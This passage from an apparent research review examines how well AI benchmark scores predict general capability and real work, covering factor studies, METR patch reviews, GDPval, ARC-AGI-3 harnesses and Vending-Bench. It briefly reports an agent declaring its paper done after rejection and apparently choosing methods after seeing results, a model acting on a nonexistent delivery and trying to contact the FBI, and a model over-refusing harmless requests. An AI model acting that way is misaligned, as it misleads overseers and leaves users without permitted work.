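The research organisation Epoch AI uses the pattern to rank models. Its Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into a single number, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method places models and benchmarks on one scale and relates them with the S-shaped curve that test designers use for single questions, treating each benchmark as one question. This lets Epoch compare models tested on different sets of benchmarks. For example, if an old model was tested on an easy and a medium benchmark, and a new one on the medium and a hard one, their scores on the medium benchmark connect them.

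The index ranks models more reliably than it measures the distances between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Modelling assumptions determine the size of each step, so a steady rise in the index doesn't show that capability is rising steadily.

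Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after removing the general dimension. The first principal component captured about half the variance, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second was only just larger than expected from random data. Models that scored high on it did better than their general capability would suggest at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and worse at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". The five lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5.

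Half is probably an overestimate of the general component's share of the variance. Many models had taken only some of the benchmarks, and Epoch filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models. A model that was unusually bad at an untested task would therefore receive an ordinary score for it, which makes the data look more uniform than it is. On the other hand, some of the remaining variance is noise.

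For an office move, the small second component might matter more than the large first one. Two models with the same index could differ in how well they operate software over many steps, and a removal firm would care more about that difference than about the models' average score across mathematics, vision and coding.

### How unrelated abilities come to correlate

As with people, a general factor doesn't show that any one model has a general ability. Anything that raises some models' scores on every task will produce the same correlations.

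Suppose a developer trains twelve models, four on a small budget, four on a medium one and four on a large one. Average scores for both French and chess are 30, 50 and 70 in the three groups. Within each group, one model is 5 points above the group's average in both subjects, one is 5 points below in both, and the other two are above in one subject and below in the other. Among models with the same budget, the correlation between French and chess is therefore zero. Across all twelve it is

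$$\frac{266.7}{266.7 + 25} \approx 0.91,$$

where 266.7 is the variance due to the training budget and 25 is the variance within each group. A single component would account for about 96% of the differences in these scores. Yet French and chess could rely on entirely separate parts of the network, and a developer who trained a model only on chess might not improve its French at all.

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks, but warns that a wide range of release dates raises the figure. Its data for METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. One long-document benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those on other benchmarks.

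In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters (the values adjusted in training) had a correlation of 0.54 with the general factor, so size accounts for only about 30% of the variance in that factor. Models also differ in the quality and quantity of their training data, which could raise many scores together.

Epoch describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on all tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

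A benchmark on something developers had never worked on would help decide between them. In the deep world, the best general models should do best on it too. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't easily tell which tasks are new to it.

### Rival explanations from psychology

Psychologists have argued about the same pattern in people for over a century. Charles Spearman, who described the general factor in 1904, thought it was a common cause, perhaps a kind of mental energy that every task uses.

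In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations could arise without one. He supposed that the mind contains a great many small, independent processes and that each test draws on a sample of them. If two tests each use a random half of 1,000 processes, about 250 of the processes will be common to both. When all the processes matter equally, the correlation is the number in common divided by the number each test uses:

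$$\frac{250}{500} = 0.5.$$

This is close to the average correlation among human tests, even though no process is general. For language models, each test would need to use about 73% of the processes to match the average correlation that Ilić and Gignac found.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in 2006. Abilities may start out independent but help one another grow, as when a child with a larger vocabulary learns more from a mathematics lesson. The abilities would then correlate by adulthood, even though they never had a common cause.

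In 2016, Kristof Kovacs proposed process overlap theory with Andrew Conway, who also co-wrote the 2023 three-factor study. They argue that tests of different abilities require some of the same executive processes, such as keeping attention on a goal. A weakness in one of these processes limits performance on many tasks, and strength in a more specialised process can't make up for it.

| Explanation | If a developer improves one narrow ability | What follows for testing by parts |
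|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Other abilities don't improve unless the cause does | A few good tests can stand in for many |
| Sampling | Other scores rise if their tests use the same small processes | A named ability is a mixture, and its score predicts tasks with a similar mixture |
| Mutualism | Other abilities may improve later, if training continues | Scores from one stage of training may be a poor guide to the next |
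| Process overlap | Performance barely changes while a shared process is weak | Evaluators should test the shared processes and look for the weakest |

Process overlap theory is closest to what critics of component tests have in mind. The system in the office move could plan very well and still fail because it lost track of the goal while reading its messages. But the theory also gives defenders something to test, since an evaluator could try to measure goal maintenance directly and check whether it limits performance on many different jobs.

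The factor studies of language models don't settle which of these explanations is right, because each explanation could account for a strong general factor. Training experiments could help distinguish between them. If a developer trained a model on one ability and others improved immediately, mutualism alone would be a poor explanation. If the others didn't improve even after further general training, that would count against mutualism and favour the explanation that the abilities are separate and developers happen to improve them together.

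### Rating tasks by what they demand

An average score gives a firm very little help in predicting how a model will do on a particular task. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, but this score doesn't show which problems it would solve. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature in April 2026) proposes rating tasks and models on the same scales.

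In the preprint, each question receives a rating from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales:

- Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, including logical reasoning, modelling other people's minds, identifying relevant information, and knowing what one doesn't know.
- Five cover knowledge, such as natural sciences or everyday life.
- Two cover other sources of difficulty. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, and volume reflects how long a competent person would need.

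A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess. Volume is included because a test can become harder without requiring more ability. For example, getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, but it takes no more skill with numbers.

For each scale, a written guide describes every level and gives three examples. In one classic puzzle, the solver must predict where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. This puzzle might rate 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the consensus of five people.

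These ratings show that some benchmarks don't measure what their builders intended. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also relied considerably on several other abilities. In some tests of reasoning about time, the questions hardly varied in difficulty on the abilities they were supposed to test.

To derive a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues follow these steps:

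1. Run the model on all the questions.
2. At each level of the scale, keep only the questions whose other demands are no higher than that level, so that something else is less likely to be the reason for a failure.
3. Calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve.
4. Find the level at which the curve passes 50%. This is the model's ability.

Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, had an ability score of 4.3 in natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions to the test would lower the model's average to below 40%, but its ability score would stay at 4.3. Including other models in the study wouldn't change that score either, but it could change the factors in a factor analysis.

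Comparing a model's abilities with a task's demands can predict where the model will fail. In an example from the paper, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. Comparing each ability with the matching demand predicts failure, because the task demands 4 of the second ability and the system has only 2. Comparing the totals would instead suggest that the task is easy, because the abilities add up to 9 and the demands to 5.

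### How well the ratings predict success

For more precise predictions, the researchers trained a small program for each of 15 models. Each program used a question's 19 numbers to estimate the chance that its model would answer correctly. Like Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, the researchers scored each program on how often it ranked right answers above wrong ones (guessing scores 0.5).

On new questions from familiar tasks, the program averaged 0.84. It scored 0.81 on whole tasks left out of its training and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. The researchers also trained a language model to predict success from the text of each question. It matched the program on familiar tasks but did slightly worse than the program on new tasks, at 0.79, and much worse on new benchmarks. Ratings of what a question demands therefore seem to predict success on new tasks and benchmarks better than patterns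 in its wording do.

The fall to 0.75 is still substantial, since the program ranks about one pair in four wrongly. It was largest for reasoning models, at between 0.05 and 0.11 compared with familiar tasks. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to gaps in the range of questions and a shortage of very hard ones, both of which a larger collection could fix. Some of the program's accuracy also comes from atypicality, volume and guessability, which aren't abilities, so good predictions are only partial evidence that the ability scales describe how a model works.

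GPT-4o both rated the questions and took the test, and its results were the easiest to predict. Its role as rater doesn't seem to explain this, because its results were also the easiest to predict with the two rival methods, which didn't use its ratings.

The collection contains text questions and few tasks that require a system to act, see the results and adapt. Extending the scales to an office move would also require a rater to notice that the lift matters, and so recognise that the request for a schedule makes a high demand on identifying relevant information. The method could then predict failures of judgment only as well as the rater had judged the task. This would be fairly easy for finished moves, but harder for a new one rated in advance.

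### When a public ranking doesn't carry over

A competition on industrial maintenance produced an apparent counterexample. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026), led by IBM researchers, analyses entries that handled tasks such as diagnosing faults in cooling equipment. Of 149 registered teams, 11 completed the requirements for a final ranking. Teams could change how the system planned its work in one track and how it carried out a plan in the other. The organisers scored each entry on 11 public scenarios and then on 11 hidden ones with unfamiliar types of equipment.

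In the execution track, the correlation between public and hidden scores was −0.13. The team with the highest public score fell from 72.7% to 45.5% on the hidden test, while two other teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%. Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores did not predict hidden performance.

That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Only 13 entries reached the hidden stage of this track, with just five different public scores, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Each of the 11 scenarios was worth 9 points, and a system that succeeds 55% of the time would often score 15 points too high or too low by luck. The organisers also took each team's best public attempt, which favours lucky ones. In the planning track, which had 20 entries, the correlation was 0.69, although scores fell by 11 points on average.

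The entries also differed less than most systems on a leaderboard, because they all used the same language model, Llama 3 70B. Teams competed on the harness, the software around the model. The strongest execution entries mostly improved things like response cleanup and error recovery. The result therefore doesn't contradict the correlations between different models' benchmark scores, but it suggests that a lead of one or two scenarios on a short public test is a weak reason to pick a product.

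Even the final ranking depended on how the organisers combined the scores. When Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of weights and scaling, the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

### What happens without a list of options

The wording of a test can raise a model's scores by indicating what to look for. In *AgentAtlas*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) gave eight models 400 short records of an AI agent's work and asked what, if anything, had gone wrong. In one version, the prompt listed nine possible answers, such as using the wrong tool or missing a constraint. In the other, the models described the problem in their own words, and a program matched each description to one of the nine answers.

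The models agreed with the intended answer in 69% to 95% of cases with the list, and in 54% to 62% without it. Individual models dropped by between 15 and 40 points when the list was removed. The list also made the differences between models look much larger, so a lead on one version was a poor predictor of a lead on the other.

Some of the drop may come from the matching, because the program could file a model's correct description of a mistake under the wrong heading. Nobody had independently checked how often this happened. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote all the records and intended answers, and there was no human-validated set. Mazaheri and Mazaheri call the study illustrative and warn against using it to rank models. The result still fits what happened in the office move, where the system had even less help than these models had without the list, because nobody had asked it to look for a mistake.

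The same study found that no model was best at everything. Claude Haiku 4.5 was best at deciding whether an agent should act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm or recover. But it did badly on a test of whether models stay useful when a document contains malicious instructions, because it refused too many harmless requests. GPT-5.4 mini stayed useful far more often.

### How far a score carries

The usefulness of a general score depends largely on the range of models being compared. In the French and chess example, someone could safely use a French test to predict whether a small model or a large one would play better chess, but not to predict which of the four large models would play best. The pattern is less clear-cut among real models, but a firm usually chooses among a few recent products of similar capability, where the high correlations in the published studies apply least.

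The conditions in which an AI agent works can affect its scores more than the model does. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) varied five things about agents, including the model, the budget and the information available. Information affected scores the most. It was also more closely associated than the model with every aspect of behaviour the paper examined, from planning to types of error, though none of these associations was strong. A score from a test that supplies all the relevant facts may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will do at work where it has to find them.

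There is hardly any evidence on whether scores on other tasks predict will. The factor studies don't isolate persistence, so they can't show whether models with high general scores are also more persistent. Researchers could find out by giving a few dozen models of similar age and size a test of goal-directedness alongside the usual benchmarks. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, which is too few for a factor analysis.

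## Whether test scores predict real work

Correlations between benchmarks don't show whether a score predicts how well a model does real work, such as writing code that a maintainer accepts, helping a beginner keep cells alive, or producing a drawing that a client will take. Most studies of such work cover only a few models, so they can reveal a gap between test scores and performance on real work, but they seldom show whether models with higher scores do better work.

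### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, called a patch, and a program runs tests on it. In the project itself, a maintainer also has to approve a patch before it is merged into the code.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined whether AI-written code that passes tests is also ready to merge, using 18 tasks from two large software projects. The tasks had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. They estimated that the four passing patches needed an average of 26 more minutes of work each, about a third of the time a person had spent on a typical task.

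All four patches lacked adequate tests. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting errors, two had other problems such as being hard to read, and one didn't do its main job correctly. In one task, the model wrote a working function for cutting up text that contains emoji, but it didn't use an existing function in the project and added unnecessary checks.

Some of these faults have little to do with judgment. The prompt told the model to run any formatting checks the project had, so a formatting error is a failure to follow an instruction. The prompt didn't mention documentation, so the model had to infer from the rest of the project what the maintainers would expect. At least three of the four patches missed something that people wanted but hadn't asked for, though the sample is far too small to estimate a rate.

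METR (2026) followed up by asking four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI patches for 95 problems. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch, and asked them to overlook missing tests. The maintainers would still have rejected about half of the patches that passed the automatic tests.

Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score, compared with 35 points without it. With only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate for merged human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so the 34% could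 become anything from 42% to 62% after adjustment.

METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons:

| Model | By automatic tests | By maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

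These figures are rough because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on both measures, but GPT-5 was second on the automatic tests and tied for last in the maintainers' assessments. Five models are too few to establish a correlation, but a firm relying on the test scores would have overrated GPT-5.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's standards. The Decoder stresses that many rejections were for functional errors, not style. In those cases the tests had missed a bug. The code-quality category comes closer to measuring judgment about what was wanted, but it also includes ordinary untidiness, so it doesn't show how many rejections were due to poor judgment. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable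 of better work. The models had one attempt each, while a human developer would usually revise a patch after hearing the maintainer's comments.

As OpenAI points out, automatic tests can also be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid solutions to only one problem. METR didn't choose those patches at random, but this evidence suggests that overly strict tests offset little of the gap.

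### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Leading language models do better than experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models help beginners do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience either to a group that could use the internet or to one that could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

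The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it was unlikely to detect a difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models may well have helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with them and 55% without, a borderline difference that could be due to chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 (somewhat harmful) to 2.62 (very helpful). The group with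 models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Experts wrote the test questions in technical language, but in a laboratory a beginner has to ask the questions, and may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials, which is a failure of knowledge or accuracy more than of judgment. Other skills are hard to put into words, and both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

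The trial measured what beginners could do with a model's help, so it provides little evidence of how well a model would do the work alone. It also can't show whether a model with a higher test score would have helped more, because everyone in the model group could choose among the same products.

### Research without a scoring key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents much more responsibility. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect that the tables of data given to a model have changed in character. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and computing time for experiments. It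 had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, and researchers who wrote the original paper graded the result.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faults on rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for a clearer rewrite. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

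The papers nevertheless scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand" and thought the agent had made choices after seeing its results. Viet Nguyen, who graded the other, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Both complained about small, hand-picked or artificial data, a lack of original ideas, and writing so dense that they struggled to see what mattered.

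The agents had been warned about much of this. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance. Its last reviews contained many of the same criticisms as the human ones, but mixed with many minor points, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims, although they needed better data or a new approach. This is good evidence that the agents were poor at judging what matters, because they already had the information they needed.

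Their persistence was poor too. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again. This looks like a weak will in the modest sense, but Kirgis and colleagues suggest instead that the agents were poor at estimating how much an AI system can do in an hour because they had learned from human writing.

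Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own way of answering the question. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is close. The coauthors disagree about what went wrong, and some blame faulty reasoning or a tendency to get stuck on an early conclusion. Most of the material from one of the two experiments is public, so readers who think the grades were too low can check it.

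### A single deliverable or a whole project

In October 2025, two groups published benchmarks based on professionals' past work and got very different results. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) requires deliverables such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses whole projects that freelancers had completed for clients, including architecture, animation and video games.

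| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks graded by people | 220 | 240 |
| Median time for a professional | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| What counts as success | An expert ranks the AI's work level with or above a professional's | Evaluators think it matches a professional's work and a client would accept it |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| GPT-5 at launch | 39% | 1.7% |

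The best system on the Remote Labor Index completed six projects out of 240, and GPT-5 completed four.

Size explains part of the difference. On GDPval, the models' success rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Suppose they fell as in Ord's original model, with the same chance of failure in every hour of human work. GPT-5's 39% on tasks of about 5 hours would become

$$0.39^{11.5/5} \approx 11\%$$

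on projects of 11.5 hours. Using average lengths instead of medians gives about 6%. Both are rough estimates, but both are well above 1.7%, so something else must matter too.

Missing context probably isn't the explanation, because both benchmarks supply plenty. The freelancers provided the briefs and files, and the researchers excluded projects that required talking to the client. But when Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse and had trouble identifying the context it needed. A removal firm that types "organise our move" would be giving its system instructions closer to the shortened ones.

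On the Remote Labor Index, 17.6% of deliverables contained corrupted files. Even if clients would have accepted all of these once the files were repaired, the success rate would have been only about 20%. Incomplete work (36%) and poor quality (46%) were much more common. Mazeika and colleagues describe one case in which the client wanted an eight-minute video and received one that lasted eight seconds.

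The kind of work seems to matter more than the file format. Agents succeeded mainly with audio, images, writing and charts for the web. They had trouble checking three-dimensional designs and games, which they would have to view from several angles or play. Checking also helped on GDPval, where GPT-5's success rate rose by five points after the researchers told it to turn its documents into images and inspect them.

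Grading could account for some of the gap, but it's hard to say which benchmark is stricter. GDPval's graders didn't know which work was the professional's, and each comparison took them over an hour. The Remote Labor Index told its evaluators which was which, and they took about 11 minutes. Its evaluators agreed with one another 94% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPval, but high agreement is expected when almost all work fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. However, GDPval can fail work that a client would accept. When experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they most often judged the work usable but worse than the professional's.

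Length and the kind of work therefore look like the main causes. Researchers could separate them by splitting the freelance projects into single deliverables and grading each one.

Even a fairly high success rate may save little time, because somebody has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time a task takes if an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the job personally if it isn't good enough:

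$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H,$$

where $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ is the time for the review, $w$ is the model's success rate and $H$ is the time the expert would need alone. For GPT-5 the averages are about 4.5, 109 and 404 minutes, with $w = 0.39$, so

$$T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes}.$$

The model works 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it saves only about 11% of the expert's time. If its success rate were below about 28%, the expert would take longer with it than working alone. The estimate assumes that experts can tell when the work is good enough, although GDPval's own experts often disagreed. The estimate would help explain an earlier METR trial, in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI in early 2025, when leading models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified.

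### Whether newer models close the gap

Most of these models are old, and newer ones have done better at work. On GDPval, the success rate rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39% for GPT-5, and on the Remote Labor Index newer agents generally came closer to completing projects than older ones. But test scores rose over the same period, so the gap between test scores and performance at work hasn't necessarily narrowed.

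METR's 2026 study compares the two trends for models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Automatic scores rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rates, which would mean the gap was growing. That result is shaky. When METR included only models that were the best available on release, the difference fell to 4 points and could easily have been chance. The models might also have done better with a newer harness, the software around them. METR used runs from before Epoch AI upgraded its harness in February 2026, which raised scores significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. Nobody has checked whether maintainers would accept more of the new patches.

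Among the researchers cited here, only Kirgis and colleagues tested models from 2026. Besides Claude Opus 4.8, they ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the question about tables, using Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The GPT agent found real data where the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. But it used up its budget in just over two days, ran experiments that were too small, and made no original contribution. The core team's earlier experiment went much better: an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app. Recent agents therefore seem to have advanced further in engineering than in open-ended research, although a few projects can't establish a trend.

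The launch scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are now a year old, and the biology trial used models from mid-2025. These results show that gaps existed, but not how large the gaps are for today's systems.

### Judgment, information or poor tests

For software, poor tests explain much of the gap between benchmark scores and real work. If a patch passes without fixing the problem, the test was incomplete, regardless of the model's judgment. Benchmarks could catch many of these faults by testing more of the program's behaviour and running the project's formatting checks. A maintainer's sense that a patch is needlessly complicated would be harder to automate.

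Missing information matters most when people give incomplete instructions, as the shortened GDPval tasks show. Dealing with it partly depends on judgment, because a good manager notices what is missing and finds it. In the biology trial, the beginners often didn't know enough to ask for what they needed, and the models sometimes gave them wrong answers. Neither fact is much evidence of whether the models had judgment.

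The research experiment is the best evidence that the agents lacked judgment, since they had time, money and repeated criticism and still didn't act on what mattered most. But they may have recognised the main problem and lacked the skill to design a better experiment. Kirgis and colleagues could test this by having a person rank the AI reviewers' criticisms before the agent sees them. A much better next draft would mean the agent had weighed the criticisms badly, but if the draft were no better, the agent probably couldn't have fixed the problems even knowing which mattered most.

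None of this work required an agent to choose its own ends, and none of it lasted for months, as some simulated businesses do.

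## Tests designed for whole systems

A freelance brief specifies what the client wants, and a programming problem describes the fault to repair, so both leave a system with fairly little to decide about its task. Some evaluators have designed tests that leave the system more to decide, such as playing a game it has never seen or running a business for months. Others collect more evidence about each task by testing its parts as well as the whole, or by having experts review everything the system did.

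### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC contests, released 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), nobody explains what the keys do, what the objects are or how to win. An AI system learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

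The first level of each game is easy and teaches the basics. Later levels require the player to combine what it learned earlier, and the designers wanted the difficulty to come from this combination, not from obscure rules. Separate tests of exploration, modelling and planning couldn't show whether a system that discovers a rule on level two will use it on level five.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them finished. If a typical successful player took $h$ actions on a level and the system took $a$, where $a$ is at least $h$, the system's score for that level is

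$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A system that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1%, so blind trial and error scores close to zero. A system that beats the human figure gets a small bonus. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in a five-level game. An unfinished level scores zero.

Suppose one system finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people do. It scores 25%. Another matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck, which earns

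$$\frac{1+2+3}{15} = 40\%.$$

This ranking follows from ARC Prize's view that intelligence is efficiency in learning something new. A firm that mainly wants the job finished might prefer the system that scored 25%.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that each game was finished by at least some people, not that a typical person finishes them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

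Working out the aim of a game takes judgment, in the sense of seeing what a situation requires. ARC Prize also lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests, but Hackett's objection about simulated goals still applies. The games are also a weak test of persistence, because most take people only a few minutes and, under the rules at launch, ARC Prize stopped a system once it had used five times as many actions as a human on a level.

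### One model with two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same private games, and ARC Prize published both results on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the runs used different harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same plain interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense the record of a long game.

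| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. When the effort setting is the same, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort.

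OpenAI had described a likely cause in July, after an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra also support this explanation.

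Neither of Astra's scores measures the model by itself, since a model that can keep only its own notes also has a harness. Burnell and colleagues would accept this, because they favour testing the whole system as people will use it. They add that the human brain has specialised modules too, and nobody tries to test a person without them. But they admit that the intelligence people attribute to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

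ARC Prize originally refused to use harnesses for its official scores, because a harness can contain its builders' solution to the problem. Roitblat has the same worry about who did the difficult part. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* treats such results as evidence that specially built harnesses don't carry over to new games. But ARC Prize says the researchers had built their harness for three other games, so it did carry over to one of the two new games.

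OpenAI's features, by contrast, contain no strategies for these games, and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products. A removal firm that plans to use Astra with those features should therefore care more about the higher score, while someone comparing developers' models under equal conditions needs the lower one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%.

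Strands Agents, which makes software for running agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness. The model's official score is 30.16%. The two scores are comparable only if they come from the same games, because the public games are easier than the private ones.

Astra's two scores are also some of the clearest evidence that organisation matters. At each effort setting, the same model played the same games, but its earlier thinking reached its later decisions in a different way. Adding a memory score to the other component scores wouldn't have predicted a gain of 36 points in one case and 80 in another, so a defender of component tests couldn't fully explain the gains by saying that the Standard harness left out memory.

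With the Provider Adapter, ARC-AGI-3 no longer leaves much room for better systems to score higher. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and aren't as open-ended as the real world.

### A year of selling snacks

A simulated business is more open-ended. The goal is to make money, but the system has to decide what to sell, whom to buy from and what to check each morning. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine and $500, and charged them $2 a day. The model could search the web, email suppliers, write notes, and instruct a second agent to restock the machine. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies and set how strongly customers reacted to prices. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and usually took 5 to 10 hours. The score was the value of the cash and stock at the end.

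Each task was simple, so the test mainly measured whether a model could keep doing the tasks in a sensible order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried, but every model had runs that went wrong. In its shortest run, Sonnet acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, failed to stock the machine, and decided to close the business, then tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued.

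Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's context window filled up, and concluded that memory limits weren't the cause. Memory may still have mattered in another way. Sonnet wrote itself a long summary every day and never retrieved it, which resembles the mistake in the office move.

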